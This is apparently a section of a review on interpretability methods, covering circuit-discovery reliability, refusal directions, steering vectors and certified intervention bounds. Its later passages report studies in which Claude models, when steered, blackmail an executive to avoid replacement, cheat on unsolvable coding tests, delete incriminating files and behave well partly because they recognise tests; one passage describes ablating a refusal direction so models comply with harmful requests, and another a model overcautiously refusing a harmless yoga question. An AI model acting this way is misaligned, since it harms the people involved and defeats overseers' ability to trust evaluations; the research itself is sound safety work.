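Now round every number in $S(C)$ to the nearest multiple of a small step $\delta$. If a circuit has $s$ edges and no edge adds or subtracts more than $B$, the number of possible rounded lists is at most

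$$\left(\left\lceil \frac{2sB}{\delta} \right\rceil + 1\right)^{D}$$

If the model has more circuits of that size than there are possible rounded lists, at least two of them must round to the same list. With enough circuits, some pair with the same list will also share few edges. If the model prefers its answer by a clear margin, differences as small as $\delta$ won't change that answer. This is related to superposition because the effects of many edges have to share a limited number of output dimensions.

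The proof assumes that the circuits stay close to the full model. Without that assumption, two circuits with the same rounded list would agree with each other, but both could be wrong. The counting also fails when there are many prompts, because $D$ grows with the number of prompts. In the proof's simplified picture, a model of GPT-2 small's shape has 156 edges, one for each head and MLP layer, and so fewer than $2^{156}$ circuits of any one size. With 100 prompts and two names to score on each, $D$ is 200 and the bound allows at least $2^{200}$ rounded lists, so the counting no longer shows that two circuits must share a list. The searches are therefore better evidence of multiple circuits than the theorem is.

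### Does the result depend on zeros?

Setting thousands of edges to zero puts a model in a state far from anything it meets in normal use, so the circuits might be a product of that state. Chen and colleagues also repeated two older methods on the name task, varying only the order in which ACDC examined the attention heads and the random starting values of Edge Pruning:

| Method | Value for removed edges | What the circuit has to match | Average number of edges | Edges in every run | Edges in any run |
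|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Zero | All the model's predictions | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 |
| ACDC | From a corrupted prompt | All the model's predictions | 353 | 174 | 608 |
| Edge Pruning | From a corrupted prompt | All the model's predictions | 499 | 226 | 787 |
| Edge Pruning | From a corrupted prompt | The right name only | 320 | 35 | 644 |

When activations were replaced with values from a corrupted prompt, about half of an average ACDC circuit appeared in every run, compared with about a seventh when they were replaced with zeros. Using zeros therefore makes the circuits differ more between runs. But the last row shows that circuits can differ almost completely even without zeros if they only have to get the name right, because more circuits meet this looser requirement.

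The smallest circuit depends more heavily on zeros. Chen and colleagues kept the edges that many circuits shared, then tested smaller and smaller sets until they reached a path of three edges. It runs from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to the values of one attention head in layer 10, and from that head to the output. With every other edge set to zero, this path chose the right name 86.7% of the time.

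A likely explanation is that this path only counts names. The head's queries and keys receive no input, so it must attend equally to every position. *Interpretability in the Wild* had classified the same head as a negative name mover, which lowers the logit of any name it attends to. "John" appears twice in the prompt and "Mary" once, so the head would lower the logit for "John" more. In the full model, the queries and keys do receive input, so the head can attend more to some positions than others.

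When Chen and colleagues removed any one of the three edges from the intact model, accuracy stayed above 99%, but removing any two reduced it to about 31%. Removing one edge already breaks the path, so the further drop must come from disrupting other routes that use the same edges. A search that excluded all three edges failed to find a good circuit for the whole task, but it succeeded when Chen and colleagues treated the two possible orders of the names as separate tasks. Whether the three edges look essential as a group therefore depends on how one defines the task.

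### How much of a group of neurons is needed

The same question arises for groups of neurons. In an example from Cammarata's essay on neurons, Qwen3-32B answers "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*, but answers "Simba" when 18 neurons are removed. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how many neurons such a change requires. The paper's two studies used much smaller models and groups of 12 neurons. Such a group has only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz could test every subset.

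In the first study, Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, and selected 12 neurons whose removal weakened the model's preference for the right answer. Setting all 12 to zero reduced the model's margin (its logit difference) by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. On ten new questions, zeroing the selected neurons reduced the margin by 24%.

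When Yavuz gave these neurons their values from other capital questions, the margin changed by about 1% at most. Their activations were nearly the same on every question, so zeroing them had removed a constant that the model relies on, not information about Paris or Stockholm. Comparison with random neurons could not have revealed this, and by the usual standards the neurons look like a group that helps the model recall capitals.

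The second study used two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz wrote 20 of them and, for each model, kept those it answered correctly and with enough confidence, which left 11 for Qwen3-1.7B, 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 10 for Gemma-3-1B. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 neurons and patched in their activations from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). This made the models prefer the intermediate answer, such as "Simba", in 10, 10 and 8 cases respectively, while patching random neurons never had this effect.

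| Model | Questions tested | Answer flipped by all 12 neurons | Smallest subset that flips it | Questions with two separate subsets that each flip it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 1 to 6 neurons | 3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 1 to 8 neurons | 7 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 1 to 7 neurons | 7 |

In 17 of the 28 questions that the full group flipped, either of two subsets with no neurons in common was enough to flip the answer. Yavuz judged these pairs by the logits and didn't check what the models would write. Part of the effect was nonspecific, because activations from a different two-step question lowered the margin considerably too.

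Separate subsets need not be separate mechanisms. Suppose each of the 12 neurons shifts the margin by which the model prefers its answer by 0.4 (an invented number). If the margin is 2, any six neurons can flip the answer, and so can the other six. If the margin is 4, flipping the answer takes 11 neurons, so no two separate subsets can each do it. The neurons do the same thing in both cases. Yavuz's results resemble this example. The neurons' effects roughly added up, and separate subsets existed for 13 of the 15 questions with a margin below 4 but only 4 of the 13 with a larger one. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the data.

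### Faithfulness scores also measure the method

If several circuits can do a task, faithfulness scores may not show which is best. According to Mahale's *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024) that apparently insignificant changes in how researchers remove the rest of the model could greatly alter a score. The score therefore depends on the researcher's choices as well as the circuit.

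Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, measured the effect of one such choice. A strict test keeps only the edges that the search selected, while a common alternative keeps all outgoing edges of any component with at least one selected edge. In Pythia-1.4B, the edges that the search selected under every condition reached about 12% accuracy on the strict test and 97% on the looser one. A reader who saw only the 97% figure would think those few edges explained nearly everything.

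### Are different circuits interchangeable?

Makou et al. and Mahale both used the software library that Miller et al. released, but reached opposite conclusions about whether different circuits do the same thing.

Makou and colleagues kept the task and the method fixed and varied how common the words in the prompt were. The model sees a series of unrelated words, such as A B C D, then later sees A B C again and has to continue with D. They ran ACDC three times on words from each of four frequency ranges and three times on a mixed sample, in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In the largest model, two circuits for the same frequency range shared an average of 38.5% of their combined edges, compared with 36.6% for two circuits for different ranges.

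Edges that appeared for only one frequency range were not specialised for it. When Makou and colleagues added them to the edges common to all five conditions, accuracy on the other conditions rose 81 to 97% as much as on the condition where they were found. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the common edges and a full circuit.

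They also replaced the residual stream at the last token with its value from a prompt in another frequency range. In the four larger models, the output followed the other prompt at least 94% of the time. This test provides little evidence about how the model finds the answer, because the replacement worked best near the end of the network, where the stream may already contain the answer.

To check that their tests could detect different mechanisms, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy a word from the prompt or recall a memorised pairing, depending on the first token. In the six models where separate ablations confirmed that these two rules used different components, edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. But because the rules also require different answers, the check doesn't show that the tests would detect two routes to the same answer, which is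 the possibility that "one mechanism" is meant to exclude. The transfer results show only that the circuits aren't specialised by word frequency.

Mahale instead varied the method, to find out whether two competent analysts would give a regulator the same explanation of a model. On GPT-2 small and the name task, Mahale combined published options for seven choices, including the search objective, the replacement value and the metric. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 yielded a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their combined edges. Mahale then turned each circuit into a standard statement about which layers contribute most to the behaviour and how many components are involved. The statements differed for 73% of pairs. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to early layers, and the next most common to late layers.

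Much of this disagreement comes from circuit size. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, 27% of pairs still emphasised different layers, compared with 38% for random circuits.

To find out whether the circuits at least behave alike, Mahale recorded which prompts each one got right. Two circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, but some agreement is bound to happen by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

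$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement to expect if the circuits' mistakes were unrelated. Kappa was 0.015, almost no better than chance. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

That conclusion is too strong. A third of the circuits have only ten edges, and circuits that small chose the right name about 51% of the time, barely better than guessing. Because they mostly fail to do the task, they can't show that the task has several mechanisms. The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, two of them would agree on 90.5% of prompts, and they agreed on about 92%. Their kappa is low because they fail on different prompts, which could happen even if they share the mechanism that succeeds on all the others.

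The same correction weakens one of Makou and colleagues' results. They report that in the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78 to 93% of individual examples. But these circuits were right 88 to 96% of the time, so they would agree on about 79 to 92% of examples even if their mistakes were unrelated. The two studies don't conflict on this measure. They differ mainly in which circuits they compare. Makou and colleagues used one method and circuits that mostly do the task, while Mahale included whatever circuits a published setting produced.

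### Redundancy in the network or in the explanations

Makou and colleagues distinguish three reasons why searches return different circuits. The search may be unstable and give different results on similar data. Several small circuits may pass the same test, so that the evidence doesn't favour any one of them. Or the network may have several independent routes to the answer. They have direct evidence for the first two reasons, and say that only targeted removal of multiple circuits could establish the third.

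Repeating a circuit search with the same settings measures how much its results vary. In Pythia-1.4B, only 21 to 27% of edges appeared in all three circuits for the same frequency range, although the circuits were about equally accurate on one another's test data. Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches and keeping the edges found in most of them.

Removing circuits can test whether a network has independent routes to the same behaviour. If it has two, removing either should leave the behaviour largely intact, and removing both should destroy it. If the two circuits are partial descriptions of one mechanism, removing either may be enough to destroy the behaviour. Chen and colleagues' two circuits for the name task look more like partial descriptions, since removing the first stopped the model from doing the task. Makou and colleagues' results also suggest partial descriptions,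 because removing a circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 of 75 cases and to under half a percent in the others. However, their circuits overlap much more than Chen and colleagues' do.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) used a related test on circuits for animacy, the distinction between living things and objects. The researchers removed the circuit they had found and searched the rest of the network for another. In all four models, the second search recovered almost nothing. The researchers note that this search might have missed a backup circuit that was spread over many more edges, or one that could be found only with different prompts or a different search objective. Removing a circuit can also damage a backup that shares some of its edges.

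If the behaviour survives removal of the first route, researchers can measure the second route's direct effect before and after the removal to see whether it was already active or took over only afterwards, as in self-repair. A network trained to have two separate routes to the *same* answer would provide the control that Makou and colleagues' experiment lacks, because researchers would know in advance what result a good test should give.

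The two algorithms that fit the XOR network pose a harder problem, because both passed every interchange intervention. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* suggests stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's states and to give a causal reason for leaving any component out. It also considers accepting more than one explanation, as physicists do with two formulations of classical mechanics that make identical predictions. Accepting several is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict or control the output. It doesn't help with circuits that share few edges, because they make different predictions about the effect of removing an edge from the full model.

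## Does a causal finding predict and control behaviour on new inputs?

Even someone who only wants to predict or control a model's output needs findings that hold on untested prompts, but most experiments report an average over prompts the researcher chose. Suppose (with invented numbers) that an edit raises the logit for refusing by 3 on 60 of 100 prompts and lowers it by 1 on the other 40. The average effect is +1.4. If only a fifth of users' prompts resemble the 60 and the rest resemble the 40, the average effect for users is −0.2.

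An edit that works every time may still not explain ordinary behaviour, for example because it activates a path that is normally dormant. An explanation needs evidence that the variable changes in ordinary runs, and by enough to affect behaviour. If moving one unit along a direction changes the logit by 0.5, an edit of 10 units changes it by about 5. But if harmful and harmless prompts normally differ by only 0.2 units along that direction, the direction accounts for a logit difference of only about 0.1 between them.

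### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between the average activations on 128 harmful instructions and on 128 harmless ones at each layer and token position. Each difference was a candidate direction, and they kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions.

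They then tested the direction on new instructions. Removing it from the residual stream made the models refuse 100 harmful instructions far less often, and adding it made them refuse harmless instructions too. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removal barely changed most models' scores on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, so general damage doesn't explain the result. However, accuracy on a test of truthfulness fell consistently, by 1.0 to 3.5 percentage points in the largest model of each family.

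In some models, the effect depended heavily on the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation). On another set of harmful requests, removing the direction made Llama-2 7B comply 79.9% of the time without a system prompt, but only 22.6% of the time with its default one. Qwen 7B complied 74.8% of the time without a system prompt and 79.2% with its default one. Arditi and colleagues found that the wording of the system prompts did not fully account for the difference between the two model families.

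Adding certain strings of characters to a harmful request stops a model from refusing it. In Qwen 1.8B, one such string reduced activity along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. This is some evidence that the direction also tracks refusal in ordinary runs, when the prompt alone changes the behaviour, but it comes from a single string in a single model.

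Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what the direction means, and that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. According to the review of later work in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal, such as refusing on safety grounds or because a request is unclear. Steering with any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing what the model should refuse and refusing too much, so different directions can have similar effects on behaviour.

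### Steering that works backwards

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured how much the effect of steering varies from one input to the next. They used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about traits such as sycophancy, where one answer shows the trait and the other doesn't. If $a(x, y_+)$ is the activation when question $x$ ends with the answer that shows the trait, and $a(x, y_-)$ the activation with the other answer, the steering vector is

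$$v = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,\,y_+,\,y_-)\in\mathcal{D}} \big[a(x, y_+) - a(x, y_-)\big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training questions. On new questions, they added $\lambda v$ to the activation at the last token, with seven values of $\lambda$ from −1.5 to 1.5. They fitted a straight line to the logit difference between the two answers and called its slope "steerability". A slope of 2 means that each extra unit of $\lambda$ raises the logit difference by 2 in favour of the trait. A negative slope means that steering has the opposite of the intended effect.

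In several of the 40 sets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope, partly because of the answer format. The models were easier to steer towards one answer letter than the other, even though the trait corresponded to "A" and "B" equally often in the training questions. The favoured letter differed between sets. In many sets, most of the variation remained unexplained.

Tan and colleagues also added instructions to the prompts to show or avoid the trait. Sets that were easy to steer with the original prompts usually remained so, with a rank correlation of 0.891 in Llama-2 7B and 0.694 in Qwen-1.5 14B. These correlations compare averages for whole sets, so they don't show that steering will work on a given question. They also don't show whether the effects shrank overall, and on average steering worked less well with the changed prompts. It tended to transfer worse when the added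 instructions had changed the model's unsteered behaviour more. This is a practical problem because people often steer a model to make it do something it doesn't normally do.

The training data can help anticipate some of these failures. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering works better when the differences $a(x, y_+) - a(x, y_-)$ point in similar directions across the training questions. If they point in many directions, their average may represent few of them well.

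### Predicting which feature will steer

Researchers usually label a feature by the text that activates it and the words it promotes. In May 2026, Anthropic reported that a feature's connections to later features also help predict what it will do. The prompt "What is the color of grass?" activated two features that looked almost the same by the usual measures, since both responded to green things and promoted the word "green". Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the other had no effect.

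The researchers ranked each feature's connections by virtual weight, adjusted for how often the two connected features are active together. The feature that changed the answer fed into features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". The other feature fed mainly into features for the numerical colour codes used on web pages, which suggested that it should matter when the model is asked for such a code. When the researchers asked for the code for green and suppressed this second feature, the model gave the code for blue.

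For a broader test, they collected 10 groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, suppressing one feature changed the answer to a particular prompt, and suppressing the others did not. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group by how likely each was to change the answer when suppressed. The score below is 0 if the right feature always comes first and 1 if it always comes last, so random guessing would average 0.5.

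| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Text that activates it | 0.457 |
| Text and promoted words | 0.446 |
| Text and later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of four, a score of 0.355 means the right feature ranked about 2.1 on average, compared with 2.5 for guessing. The improvement is modest and based on only ten groups. The task was also easier than a real search, because every group contained exactly one feature that worked.

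The same method picked out one of several "desperation" features in Claude Haiku 4.5, the only one whose connections suggested acting on desperation instead of discussing it. Strengthening this feature made the model use blackmail in a test scenario, and none of the other candidates had this effect. Anthropic presents these results as preliminary.

### Suppressing evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

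Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in tests that tempted it to misbehave, but it often wrote that it seemed to be in a test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an attempt to find out whether the good behaviour depended on recognising the test. Google DeepMind's interpretability team cites this audit in support of its pragmatic approach.

The researchers chose 14 directions that might represent this recognition. Ten were sparse autoencoder features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of short prompts, such as one that called a scenario fictional and one that called it real. The researchers steered away from one direction at a time, at every token, and adjusted the strength by trial and error to get the largest effect without making the text incoherent.

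| Test | Unmodified model mentions a test | Misaligned actions, unmodified | Misaligned actions, one direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 scenarios with a chance to misbehave, such as by deleting evidence | Over 80% | 0% | At most 8–9%, usually 0–5% |
| 50 research-sabotage scenarios | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial-crime scenarios | 10% | 0% | 0% |

As a control for the first test, the researchers steered with ten random features at the same strength as the chosen features. The random features reduced mentions of a test less and caused no misaligned actions, so a disturbance of that size alone doesn't explain the result. They are a weaker control for the four directions from pairs of prompts, which had different sizes. The 8–9% rate is also the largest among 14 directions, and picking the largest result tends to overstate an effect. It was still below the rate of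 about 11% for the unmodified Claude Sonnet 4, an earlier model.

Anthropic considers two other explanations. Steering may have impaired the model's reasoning, since the steered model deleted incriminating files without discussing whether it should. The directions might also mix recognition of a test with ethical behaviour, though their labels and the prompts used to derive them make this less likely.

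To study unmodified behaviour, the researchers collected 1,000 responses from an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved more often. Among responses that didn't mention a test, activity in four of the features predicted misaligned actions slightly better than chance. They concluded that these features explain a small part of the variation between responses. This may understate the features' importance, because a factor present in every response can matter without predicting differences between them, just as oxygen is necessary for fire but doesn't predict which house will burn. During training, the features also became more active on such scenarios while misbehaviour became rarer. Anthropic infers that recognising tests probably accounts for some of the improvement, and other changes for the rest.

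Even a good match between a feature's label and its effect doesn't show that the labelled concept is the cause. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) found that steering GPT-OSS-20B with sycophancy features increased evaluation awareness about as much as steering it with scheming features. Changing the prompt can also control behaviour better than steering. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) studied a model that outputs a marker when it treats a prompt as an evaluation. Stating in the prompt that the scenario was not an evaluation brought the marker's frequency close to zero, and steering was less effective.

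Anthropic reports that the later Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than previous models, and that its internal representations largely distinguish tests from real use. So far, this has had only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

### Emotion concepts and blackmail

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represent emotions. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, the researchers averaged the activations over that emotion's stories, subtracted the average for all emotions, and removed directions along which activations varied strongly in emotionally neutral text. They stress that the results don't imply that the model feels anything.

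They steered the model in a scenario where an AI assistant learns that the company will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge is having an affair. A strength of 0.05 means adding a vector 5% as long as a typical residual-stream activation. The table shows how often the model resorted to blackmail:

| Emotion | Steering away (−0.05) | No steering | Steering towards (+0.05) |
|---|---|---|---|
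| Desperate | 0% | 22% | 72% |
| Calm | 66% | 22% | 0% |

In seven programming tasks with no honest solution, the model could admit this or cheat to pass the tests. The rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70% as the steering strength for "desperate" went from −0.1 to +0.1. In one example where this steering led to cheating, the text showed no sign of desperation.

Steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, so the effect doesn't depend only on whether the emotion is positive or negative. Steering towards anger increased blackmail up to a strength of about 0.025 and then reduced it. The lower blackmail score didn't mean better behaviour, because at a strength of 0.1 the model told the whole company about the affair and had nothing left to threaten the executive with.

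Sofroniew and colleagues ran six versions of the blackmail prompt 50 times each without steering. The versions that led to more blackmail had more "desperate" activity and less "calm" activity, even before the response began. This timing is consistent with the activity influencing blackmail, but something else in the prompts could have raised both, and six versions is a small sample. The blackmail experiments also used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, because the final version recognised the test too often to blackmail at all, so the 22% figure doesn't describe the released model.

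A separate experiment more systematically compared ordinary activity with the effects of steering. The model chose between pairs of 64 activities, such as formatting data or helping someone commit fraud. It tended to prefer options that evoked more "blissful" activity and was less likely to choose those that evoked more "hostile" activity. The researchers then steered on half of the options and left the rest unsteered. Across 35 emotions, the correlation between an emotion's ordinary relationship with preference and its steering effect was 0.85. This is better evidence that the emotion representations play a role in normal behaviour than a large steering effect alone. However, the steering strength was 0.5, ten times as high as in the blackmail table, so the size of these effects may not reflect ordinary runs.

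### Error bounds for a stated population

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes a statistical procedure for reporting results like these. The researcher first states a population of inputs $\mathcal{D}$, a population of interventions $\Pi$, and a score $Y$ between 0 and 1. Her target is the average score over both populations:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X, I) \sim \mathcal{D} \times \Pi}\big[Y(X, I)\big]$$

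She estimates it by drawing inputs and interventions at random. If she fixes the number of tests $n$ in advance and their average score is $\hat\theta_n$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$

$$|\hat\theta_n - \theta| \leq \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Suppose a researcher restores a group of heads in 1,000 randomly drawn pairs of prompts, and the patches recover 0.80 of the logit difference on average. At 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), the margin is 0.043, so the true average is between about 0.76 and 0.84.

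This guarantee fails if she checks the result as she goes and stops when it looks good, because every check is another chance to be misled by luck. Asiaee's simplest solution is to divide the allowed error among all possible stopping points:

$$\delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}, \qquad b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}$$

The values of $\delta_n$ add up to $\delta$, so with 95% confidence the estimate stays within $b_n$ of the true average at every $n$ simultaneously. After 1,000 tests the margin is 0.095, which gives a range from about 0.71 to 0.90. This range is wider than it would be if the number of tests were fixed in advance, because it has to hold whenever testing stops.

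A sharper method takes into account how much the scores vary, since the average is easier to estimate when they vary little. On the name-choosing task in GPT-2 small, restoring 13 heads recovered an average of 0.972. The sharper method needed 357 tests to establish that the true average was at least 0.95, while the simple method had not established this after 2,000.

A researcher can also test interventions more often if she suspects they will fail. If she tests an intervention four times as often as it occurs in $\Pi$, she gives each result a quarter of the weight, so she is still estimating the same quantity. In Asiaee's experiments, this method was slower than random sampling at certifying high scores and had no clear advantage at confirming low ones.

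The guarantee covers only the average for the stated populations. In the example above, the patch might recover 0.88 on the 90% of prompts that use common sentence templates and 0.08 on the other 10%. The overall average would still be 0.80, and the bound would be correct. But the patch would hardly work for someone who used only the rare templates.

The choice of interventions matters too. Asiaee simplified a network that recognises handwritten digits and checked whether the simpler version responded to swapped activations the same way as the original. The two agreed in 98.4% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in only 55.9% when the chance was 50%.

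Asiaee's patching score can hide failures because it sets negative recovery to 0 and anything above full recovery to 1. A patch that fully restores the behaviour on half of the prompts and pushes equally far the wrong way on the other half would score 0.5, although its average effect is zero. The score would therefore hide the backwards steering that Tan and colleagues found. A score from −1 to 1 would show it, but the margins above would double.

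Asiaee states that the method estimates a quantity without showing which mechanism is responsible. Groups of 3, 7, 9, 11 and 13 heads all recovered at least 0.95 on average in the name-choosing task, so a certified score doesn't show which group best describes the model. Someone who tests many groups and reports the best also needs wider margins.

For a yes-or-no outcome, exact calculations give tighter bounds. If the 100 scenarios in the first test of Sonnet 4.5 were independent random draws from a larger population, the true rate of misaligned actions could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence, even though the test found none. That bound would apply only to similar scenarios, not to real use. The model recognised most of the scenarios as tests, and it may see fewer signs of testing in real use.
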